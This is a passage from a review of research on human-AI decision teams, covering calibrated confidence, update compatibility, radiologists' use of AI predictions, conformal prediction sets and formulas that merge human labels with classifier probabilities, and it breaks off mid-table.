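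The payoffs may explain part of this. Recommendations about the other objects were wrong 15% of the time, so accepting one earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, and players lost little by being cautious. Ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. Real classifiers also tend to make scattered errors. A doctor and a model may use different information about a patient, for example, so two patients who look alike to the doctor can get recommendations of very different quality.

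Designers can also tell people where a system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which participants saw descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could improve joint performance, but the benefit depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong.

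### When a better model makes the team worse

A person who has learned where a system fails may have to relearn this after an update. Another 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues found that an update can raise a model's accuracy and still worsen the team's performance. They measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

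Marvin's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose that out of 100 objects, the old Marvin is wrong about 20 small circles and right about everything else. A player who knows this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns 320 cents. A new version is right about the small circles but wrong about 10 large squares, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The player still overrides it on small circles, accepts 70 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and earns 280 − 160 = 120 cents. Once the player learns the new pattern, they earn 360 cents with the same model.

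The compatibility of this update is 70/80, or 87.5%. An update that fixed 8 of the 20 small circles and changed nothing else would be slightly less accurate, at 88%, but fully compatible. The player would still earn 320 cents from the first day.

Developers can train an updated model for compatibility by penalizing mistakes that the old model did not make. A larger penalty protects what users have learned, but usually reduces accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, because a user may have relied on the old model for only some kinds of cases. The benefit varied greatly between users, and some versions of the method did worse on average than using the same penalty for everyone.

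### Explanations and confidence

An explanation might help people notice that an AI's recommendation is wrong. Earlier experiments had found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its answers. But in the studies reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its explained answers. The explanations could therefore have raised people's accuracy by persuading them to follow the AI more often, even if they didn't help people spot its mistakes.

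The researchers therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants saw the correct answer after each decision. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

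One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer, and in some versions also the words that supported the opposite answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate on all three tasks than either the AI or people alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. None of the explanations significantly improved on this, including those prepared by a person. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

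On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and seeing obvious mistakes may have made them wary of the AI.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which showed the case for the opposite answer only when the AI's confidence was below its median, about 89%. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve.

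The AI's confidence alone may have left little for explanations to add. Of the AI's eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, seven were in the less confident half, so someone who accepted all 25 confident answers would get 24 right. If they judged the other 25 reviews alone, with the usual accuracy of 82%, they would get about 20.5 more right, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. People may find the less confident reviews harder than average, but this estimate matches the accuracy participants achieved. To do much better, participants would have needed to be more accurate on the reviews where the AI was unsure, and highlighting words did not help them do that.

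Participants' opinions did not reliably show whether the explanations worked. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive, human-made explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Is the most accurate model the best adviser?

If people ignore a model's low-confidence advice, the accuracy of that advice doesn't matter. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, used this idea to train models that advise people. Like Wilder and colleagues, they optimised the model for the team's performance, but they let the person decide when to take over.

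In their model, the person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. If the person would be right with probability a, and the AI is right with probability p, accepting is better when

p − (1 − p)β ≥ a − (1 − a)β − λ,

which simplifies to

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose a person who always solves cases correctly gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 point for a mistake, and loses 0.5 points for the effort of solving a case. This person accepts any machine answer given with at least 75% confidence and solves the rest, earning 0.5 points for each. Training can therefore give up accuracy on cases below 75% confidence to make the machine more accurate on cases above it, or to move more cases above it.

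The table compares the results of training simple linear models in this way with those of ordinary training, as reported by Bansal and colleagues. Expected utility is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, and realised utility from the right and wrong answers the team would have given.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk (FICO) | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
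| German credit | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| Deaths in hospital | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Artificial data, crescent shapes | −2.0 points | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Artificial data, built to show the effect | −16.5 points | +0.102 | +0.061 |

The method usually improved the measure it was trained on, but realised utility fell on all four real datasets, and again on all four with small neural networks. On the FICO data, the new model was never confident enough for the person to accept its answers, so the person solved every case alone.

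Bansal and colleagues found that the mismatch remained when they searched exhaustively over very simple models, so the training procedure was not its only cause. The way they calculate expected utility suggests a reason. Suppose the model is 80% confident about a group of cases and is right on 80% of them. Accepting its answers gives an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per case, more than the 0.5 from having the person solve them. But the training measure adds only 0.6 for each right answer and subtracts 0.6 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.36. The measure is therefore higher when these cases go to the person, although the team would do better by accepting the model's answers.

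Other models could do better in principle. When the exhaustive search optimised realised utility directly, it beat ordinary training on four of six datasets, although both gains on real data were below 0.01. The study also used simulated people, who were equally accurate on every case, took the AI's confidence at face value and always made the best choice given that confidence.

### How radiologists combine a prediction with their own reading

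Radiologists do none of this reliably, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The 2026 revision covers an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, CheXpert, estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The radiologists also gave probabilities, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, mainly for two findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

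The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's and slowed the radiologists by about 4%, but it did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

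On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The predictions improved decisions when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but led to worse decisions by those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how radiologists updated their beliefs. They used a model based on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

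log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from own reading.

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's prediction (b = 1) and the radiologist's own reading (d = 1), but counts only what the prediction adds to that reading. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

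Radiologists who treat the AI's reading and their own as independent can move in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself, because even a small move in the right direction brings them closer to the right answer.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 50% chance of having it, and the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the AI's estimate looks like further evidence of disease, and with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 the radiologist's estimate rises to about 59%. But the radiologist's original 50% already took into account a suspicious shadow on the X-ray. If the AI found the same shadow less worrying, an ideal reasoner might lower the estimate instead.

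The data fit this account. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent moved the estimate in the opposite direction from correct reasoning, and the AI's predictions increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the theory predicted an improvement, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the theory allowed either result, and the error rose by 0.032. The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

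### Why Agarwal and colleagues would divide the cases

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to work out who should read it for cloudy areas in the lungs: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They counted $10 for a radiologist's time and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every case alone. As the cost rises, radiologists should read more cases, up to 51%, but most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI is more accurate than an assisted radiologist when it is confident that nothing is wrong, and its predictions tend to mislead radiologists when it is unsure. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists who can see the AI's prediction.

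This supports computing how to divide work between people and machines, as Horvitz and Paek proposed for telephone calls, but the policy considers one condition at a time, while a radiologist usually checks an X-ray for many. The comparison also depends on CheXpert, an academic system from 2019. A stronger model would probably leave fewer cases for radiologists, unless they had information that it lacked.

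Still, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. However, a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own skill more accurately. A hospital might therefore do better by choosing which radiologists see the predictions, as well as for which cases.

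### Should the person judge first?

People might resist bad advice better if they committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Otherwise they may anchor on the AI's answer and not move far enough from it. Earlier experiments with members of the public had mixed results. One found that judging first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, another found a very small gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference.

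In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, again including Horvitz, compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers along with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could change their own.

The participants judged first and almost never changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. The radiologists in the knee study, who also judged first, were similarly reluctant to change a wrong answer.

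| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which experts were expected to agree.

Judging first partly protected people from the AI's mistakes, but it also made them miss some of its correct advice. The AI was right 94% of the time, so the second effect mattered at least as much. But with so few radiologists, the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

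Neither group came close to complementarity. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have been right about 93% of the time, more often than either group. Those answers would be useless in a clinic, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when most answers are "no".

Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice did not take noticeably longer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that revisiting a finished diagnosis takes mental effort, which may be why these radiologists paid so little attention to the advice. They propose showing the advice from the start, but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with high-confidence AI advice about a critical finding.

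Agarwal and colleagues also varied the order in which radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI in the experiment reported in their 2026 revision. They found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. But the radiologists worked through whole sets of cases under one condition before starting the next, so the experiment did not test the effect of asking for a provisional answer moments before showing the AI's.

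### Choosing from a shorter list

Another approach spares people from deciding when to trust the AI. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the AI narrows the possible answers to a shorter list, and the expert must choose from it.

Conformal prediction builds the lists using a set of cases with known answers. The designer checks what score the classifier gave the true label in each case, then sets a cut-off that, say, 95% of those scores pass. For a new case, the list contains every label whose score passes the cut-off. It will include the true label about 95% of the time, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The list might have one label for an easy case and six for a hard one.

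A stricter cut-off makes the expert's choice easier but leaves out the true label more often. Suppose an expert is right 70% of the time when choosing among all the labels, and the classifier alone is right 75% of the time. If the lists include the true label in 95% of cases, the expert might pick it 85% of the time when it is there, and so be right in 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81% of cases. If shorter lists include it in only 80% of cases, the expert might pick it 95% of the time when it is there, but would be right in only 76% of cases overall. Straitouri and colleagues developed an efficient search for the cut-off that helps experts most. In simulations, some using real experts' predictions, experts were more accurate with the system.

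*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni et al., 2024) shows that conformal prediction often can't produce the best lists of labels, because its cut-off adds labels in order of the classifier's scores, regardless of which ones the expert tends to confuse.

Suppose the classifier gives labels A, B and C accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expert cannot tell A from B but always recognises C.

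| List shown to the expert | Chance of a right answer |
| --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0.4 |
| A, B, C | 0.6 |
| A, C | 0.7 |

The last list is best because it removes the only choice the expert finds hard. No cut-off can produce it, since any cut-off that includes C also includes B.

Ten labels allow 1,023 possible lists for each case, and each extra label roughly doubles that number. De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best lists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every problem. They instead use a greedy algorithm, which builds each list step by step.

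Shorter lists give some control back to a computed policy, and the expert no longer has to guess when the AI is reliable. But an expert who knows something the classifier doesn't, as in Meehl's broken leg example, cannot give the right answer if it is not on the list. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where the expert is good at choosing among a few likely answers than to tasks where the expert's main contribution is to notice a very unlikely one.

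### Learning from outcomes

Marvin's players and the people judging reviews saw the correct answer after every decision, so they could learn when to trust the AI rather than themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest studying whether training or experience could correct the radiologists' errors.

Feedback of this kind is hard to provide in medicine. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. A radiologist who follows the AI in raising a false alarm may therefore learn of the mistake from follow-up tests, but may never learn of it after following the AI in wrongly clearing a patient. Feedback from ordinary hospital records could teach radiologists to distrust the AI when it reports disease but not when it reports none.

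## Merging a human label with a classifier's probabilities (2021–2022)

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave probabilities, so a formula could merge their predictions with the AI's, but people usually just name an answer. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents a way to merge that answer, or label, with a classifier's probabilities. The method needs one label from one person, whereas earlier systems had merged machine vision with brain signals or the votes of several volunteers.

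### The formula

The method has four steps:

1. Calibrate the classifier's probabilities.
2. Estimate the person's confusion matrix.
3. For a new image, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the chance that the person would give this label to an image of that class.
4. Divide the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, if the person gives label i, the merged probability of class j is

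φᵢⱼmⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖmₖ,

where mⱼ is the classifier's calibrated probability for class j, and φᵢⱼ is the share of class-j images that the person labels i.

Suppose a person says "dog" for 10% of cats, 80% of dogs and 20% of foxes, and has just said "dog". The table shows the result of merging that label with a classifier's low-confidence prediction and then with a high-confidence one.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
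| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the person says "dog" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unsure classifier | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.050 | 0.320 | 0.020 |
| Merged probability | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Confident classifier | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Merged probability | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

This person is eight times as likely to say "dog" when shown a dog as when shown a cat, so the label multiplies the odds of dog over cat by eight. That is enough to overturn the unsure classifier's preference for cat, but not enough to overturn a 95-to-4 preference.

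The merged answer can also differ from both the classifier's and the person's. Suppose the classifier gives cat 0.50, dog 0.45 and wolf 0.05, and the person says "wolf". This person labels 1% of cats, 30% of dogs and 80% of wolves as "wolf". Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by these rates gives 0.005 for cat, 0.135 for dog and 0.04 for wolf. Dividing each by their sum makes dog the merged answer, with a probability of 0.75.

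The formula assumes that the two judgements are independent given the true class. Among pictures of dogs, for example, the person must be no more likely to say "cat" when the classifier gives "cat" a higher probability. The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because a dark or blurry picture is hard for both.

### When the classifier is overconfident

Suppose the classifier gives cat 0.95, dog 0.04 and fox 0.01 to a group of images of which only 50% are cats, 40% are dogs and 10% are foxes. If the person says "dog", the formula's answer is cat, with a probability of 0.74. With the correct frequencies, it would be dog, with a probability of 0.82. An overconfident classifier can outweigh almost anything the person says, while an underconfident one gives nearly equal probabilities, so the merged answer mostly repeats the person's.

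Kerrigan and colleagues calibrate with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of T = 2 turns 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into about 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. If the person then says "dog", dog becomes the most probable label, at 0.58. Changing the temperature doesn't change the classifier's own first choice, so two versions of a classifier can be equally accurate alone but differ in how well they work when combined with a person's label. When Kerrigan and colleagues varied the temperature of a single network, the team's error rate approached the network's as the network became overconfident, and the person's as the network became underconfident. The team made fewer errors with the calibrated network than at either extreme.

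They also give a condition for success. The merged answer is right whenever

(m for the true class / largest other m) × (φ for the true class / largest other φ) > 1,

where each φ is the person's chance of giving this label to an image of that class. Their main theorem simplifies this by replacing each "largest other" value with 1 minus the value for the true class. That is safe for the classifier, whose probabilities add up to 1, but not for the person. Suppose 20% of images are dogs and the rest are cats, the classifier always gives dog 0.2, and the person says "dog" for 90% of dogs and 50% of cats. The merged answer is then always cat, which is right 80% of the time, yet the theorem as stated guarantees at least 98%. The longer condition does not have this problem, and it supports the same practical point, that a team's accuracy depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy.

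### How few labels it takes

A confusion matrix for ten classes has 100 entries, and estimating each one by counting would take many labels. Kerrigan and colleagues start from a guess that the person is right about as often as the classifier was on its training data and makes every kind of mistake equally often. They then adjust this guess using the person's actual labels. Temperature scaling adds only one more number to estimate.

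With this initial guess, ten images with known classes were enough to make the merged answers more accurate than either the person's or the classifier's. That is about one image per class, so the matrix must still have been close to the initial guess. It seems to be enough at first to know roughly how reliable the person is, though the details matter more later. A version that described the person by a single accuracy figure also learned quickly but fitted the data less well.

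Another version needs no correct answers. It estimates the true classes from the person's labels and the classifier's probabilities, uses those estimates to update the confusion matrix and the temperature, and repeats. It needs more human labels, but it also became more accurate than either the person or the classifier.

### Tests on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of everyday images that people had already labelled online. CIFAR-10H, from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet-16H has 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, each at four levels of distortion. The distortion randomly shifts the waves of light and dark that make up an image, and each level (80, 95, 110 or 125) is the size of the largest shift.

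The table shows error rates for some of the classifiers. The "labels only" method ignores the classifier's probabilities and uses a confusion matrix for the classifier, as it does for the person.

| Images and classifier | Person | Classifier | Labels only | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.62% | 11.28% | 4.70% | 3.83% |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 4.71% | 2.78% |
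| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.62% | 3.25% | 3.39% | 2.01% |
| ImageNet-16H, distortion 80, VGG-19 | 9.99% | 11.10% | 6.78% | 6.03% |
| ImageNet-16H, distortion 110, VGG-19 | 22.99% | 15.51% | 14.07% | 11.62% |
| ImageNet-16H, distortion 125, VGG-19 | 39.76% | 22.07% | 21.89% | 19.63% |

The merged answers were more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone in all twelve of the tests that Kerrigan and colleagues report in this detail. Even merging with ResNet-110, which was wrong more than twice as often as the person, removed about a sixth of the person's errors. On CIFAR-10H, the labels-only method did little or no better than the more accurate of the two alone, so most of the gain came from using the classifier's confidence about each image.

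Merging helped less on badly distorted images. It removed 40% of the better judge's errors at level 80 but only 11% at level 125. Calibration made no clear difference at level 125, although it lowered the error rate in the other tests.

For the human label in these tests, Kerrigan and colleagues picked one at random from those available for each image, so the single confusion matrix describes a crowd of online workers rather than one person. A matrix for one individual might capture that person's habits better, but it would require collecting enough of their labels first.

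### Counting the same evidence twice

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the independence assumption by measuring how much the person's label and the classifier's still depend on each other once the true class is known. The measure, which is zero if they are independent, was between 0.03 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10H, but on ImageNet-16H it rose from 0.12 at the lowest distortion to as much as 0.36 at the highest.

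This dependence becomes a bigger problem as classifiers improve. Suppose 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are the best probabilities anyone could work out from an image, and the person sees only that image. If the person says "dog", the label adds nothing to what the classifier has already used, so the probability of dog should stay at 0.4, but the formula raises it to 0.82. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the merged probabilities must be wrong in such a case, unless the person's labels carry no information about the class.

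They varied the temperature of a VGG-19 network on ImageNet-16H and merged its probabilities with real human labels. The best-calibrated version of the network never produced the best merged predictions. Kerrigan and colleagues compared calibrated networks with badly miscalibrated ones, so this result does not quite contradict theirs. The best temperature for merging may be close to the one that calibrates the network best, but not equal to it.

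Nalisnick and colleagues then used photographs of skin lesions and simulated people. One simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Merging with this person worked best when the image classifier was best calibrated, as the theory predicts. Another simulated person used the same image network as the classifier, and merging with this one gave the most accurate answers when the classifier was worst calibrated.

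The formula is therefore safest when the person knows something the classifier doesn't, as in Meehl's broken leg example. Deferral handles such knowledge less well, because the policy must choose between person and machine without access to that knowledge, whereas merging uses the person's label, which already reflects it.

### Mixed pairs against pairs of the same kind

A person who labels an image "dog" may be certain or guessing. The 145 people who labelled ImageNet-16H also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that uses these ratings and drops the independence assumption.

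In the model, each judge, whether a person or a classifier, has a score for every possible label of an image. The true label's score is higher on average than the others, and the judge's skill is the size of this gap relative to the random variation in the scores. This variation can be correlated between two judges. A classifier's scores can all be calculated from its probabilities. A person's scores are hidden, but the person tends to choose the label with the highest score and to give a higher confidence rating when that score is high. The model estimates each judge's skill and the correlation between judges from images with known classes, then uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each label for a new image.

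The same model can combine answers from two people or two machines, so Steyvers and colleagues could test whether a person and a machine together do better than either of those pairs. This test is stricter than complementarity as defined earlier, because any second opinion may help.

A person paired with a machine was generally more accurate than two people or two machines, especially on heavily distorted images. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. The main exception was AlexNet, the weakest machine. A person paired with it was not always more accurate than two people.

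Averaged over five networks, the full model correctly classified 93.3% of the least distorted images and 74.8% of the most distorted. Removing people's confidence ratings lowered these figures to 92.8% and 73.8%, while removing the networks' probabilities instead lowered them to 91.1% and 70.1%. The ratings are easy to collect, and they helped about as much as correcting for the classes people habitually confuse.

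### How far apart the two can be

Steyvers and colleagues derived when a mixed pair should win. If two judges have skills s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, their combined skill is

r = √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

The pair's accuracy increases with r. With two possible labels, it is Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The table applies this to a person who chooses between two labels and is right 80% of the time. It uses correlations of 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines, which roughly match those Steyvers and colleagues estimated.

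| Accuracy of one machine | Person and machine | Two people | Two machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| 80% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 91.7% |

The mixed pair is the most accurate only when the machine's accuracy is between about 75% and 88%. Below that range two people do better, and above it two machines do. But in every row, the person and machine together beat either of them alone. Adding a person to a 90% accurate machine gains 1.2 points, so the team is complementary, but adding a second machine would gain slightly more and probably cost less.

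Steyvers and colleagues compared this theory with 320 combinations of networks, training and distortion. The mixed pairs did best within a similarly narrow range, where people and machines had similar accuracy. If a person's and a machine's scores were uncorrelated, the range in the two-label example would widen to about 66% to 98%. Steyvers and colleagues therefore suggest that designers make an AI adviser as independent of human judgement as possible, for example by changing its training objective.

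### Choosing whose labels to use

The formula extends easily to several people. Singh, Jain and Jha, in *On Subset Selection of Multiple Humans To Improve Human-AI Team Accuracy*, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the matching entry from every person's confusion matrix. In the earlier example, cat remained more likely after one person said "dog" because the classifier was confident. If a second, equally reliable person also says "dog", the probability of dog rises to 0.72. But if an odd shadow misled both people, the formula counts the same mistake as two pieces of evidence.

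If the matrices were exact and the judgements independent, leaving someone out could never improve accuracy on average, because the formula would already weight a poor judge's label correctly. In practice, people make some of the same mistakes, and their matrices are estimated from limited data. According to the project's web page, *Combining Human AI Predictions*, naively merging many people's labels can lead to poor accuracy.

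Singh and colleagues therefore choose a subset of people for each image. For each possible class, their algorithm calculates the probability φ that each person would have given their label if that class were the true one, and keeps the people whose φ is above one half. It then multiplies the odds, φ/(1 − φ), of the people it keeps, and uses the group with the largest product. This rule can discard useful evidence. Someone who says "dog" for 40% of dogs and 5% of other animals is left out of the group for dog, even though their label multiplies the odds of dog over any other animal by eight.

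The algorithm also needs everyone's label before it can choose, so it saves no human effort. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses people before collecting their labels. It uses the classifier's probabilities and each person's confusion matrix to predict the label that person would give. It then asks only the people selected using these predictions and merges their real labels with the classifier's output.

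Although the predicted labels were right only about 25% to 35% of the time, the system was about as accurate as Singh and colleagues' method, at a much lower cost. A version with a strict budget lowered the cost further but was less accurate. The people were simulated, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, and the classifiers were right on only 56.74% of CIFAR-10H images and 43.40% of ImageNet-16H images. Almost any competent person can help classifiers this weak, so the test does not show how much the system would save with a good classifier.

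Other methods choose people in different ways. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) treats the experts' consensus as the correct answer, as CrowdSynth did with volunteers. Its method combines model predictions with the experts' answers so far to estimate what the whole panel would say, so users can trade accuracy against the number of experts they ask. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) has several experts choose from a short list made by conformal prediction. Its method favours experts who would tend to pick a label on the list anyway, and usually takes the majority answer. In simulations with real people's labels from both datasets, this method did better than choosing experts at random.

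### Merging with stronger image models

The networks in these tests date from the 2010s, and current image models are far more accurate on ordinary photographs. The formula implies that people will have less to add to these newer models. A label that multiplies the odds of dog over cat by eight can change the answer only if the classifier's confidence in cat is below 8/9, or about 89%. If a well-calibrated classifier is nearly always right, its confidence will rarely be that low, so it will rarely be worth asking this person.

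A person can help a machine that is somewhat more accurate than people. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the 2022 model with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each judge and adds up the weighted judgements. The regression was more accurate than the 2022 model on ImageNet-16H and ran far faster. On the most distorted images, where most of the networks beat people, adding a person improved every team of one or two networks. But Yáñez and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as the gap between machines and people widens, since a person cannot improve the accuracy of a machine that is never wrong.

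Yáñez and colleagues also found that ignoring confidence did not hurt their method on these images, whereas removing the networks' probabilities had clearly hurt the 2022 model. They attribute their result to the networks' tendency to give high probabilities to their answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a related problem that calibration cannot fix. On some of its datasets, an AI was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

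*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local details into a whole image. On one set of questions, three vision-language models scored between 18% and 30%, while two people averaged 67%. Across the whole benchmark, which side did better depended on the type of puzzle. The best model led people by 88% to 71% on one type, while people led by 89% to 18% on another. When the differences are this large and depend on the type of task, it is simpler to divide the cases between people and models than to merge their answers.

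People and machines still seem to make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which used safety-related judgements rather than image tasks, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a model was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. At least one of the pair was right in 78% to 79% of cases when a human group was paired with a model, and in 75% when the two models were paired.

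However, merging also requires knowing how much to trust each answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults. In June 2026 the best models were about as accurate as people in their twenties and thirties, and Steyvers and colleagues' theory predicts that pairing a person with a model helps most when their accuracy is similar. But the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Some were also biased towards one answer to a degree not seen in people. A confusion matrix for each model could correct for that bias, but that is the labels-only method, which added little on CIFAR-10H.

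## When a combination can beat both of its members (2022–2026)

In experiments, merging a person's label with a classifier's probabilities often beat both, but this did not settle when such a gain is possible in general. Since 2022, several groups have tried to answer that question mathematically. Some of their theorems rule out complementarity in situations where others guarantee it, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how a team may combine two answers and what is known about its members.

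### Relying on the right member for each kind of case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types, such as sharp and blurry X-rays. On type i, the person alone has an average loss hᵢ and the machine has aᵢ. They assume that the team's loss on each type depends only on these two numbers and always lies between them. The team's loss on type i is then a weighted average,

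wᵢ × hᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × aᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the team relies on the person for that type.

Complementarity is impossible if the weight is the same for every type. The team's overall loss is then wH + (1 − w)A, where H and A are the overall losses of the person and the machine, and a weighted average cannot be below the smaller of the two. Complementarity is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type, because the team then cannot beat that member on any type.

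When the machine is at least as good overall, the team achieves complementarity exactly when

(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h).

The covariance on the right is large when the team relies more on the person for types where the machine does comparatively badly. The proof uses the team's loss minus the machine's, which is w(h − a) on each type. The average of this product is the product of the averages of w and h − a plus their covariance, so the team beats the machine overall exactly when the condition holds.

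Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with two examples, each with two equally common types of case. The weights and overall losses are the same in both examples, but in the second the person and the machine differ more on each type.

| | Person's loss | Machine's loss | Weight on the person | Team's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| First example, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
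| First example, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.53 |
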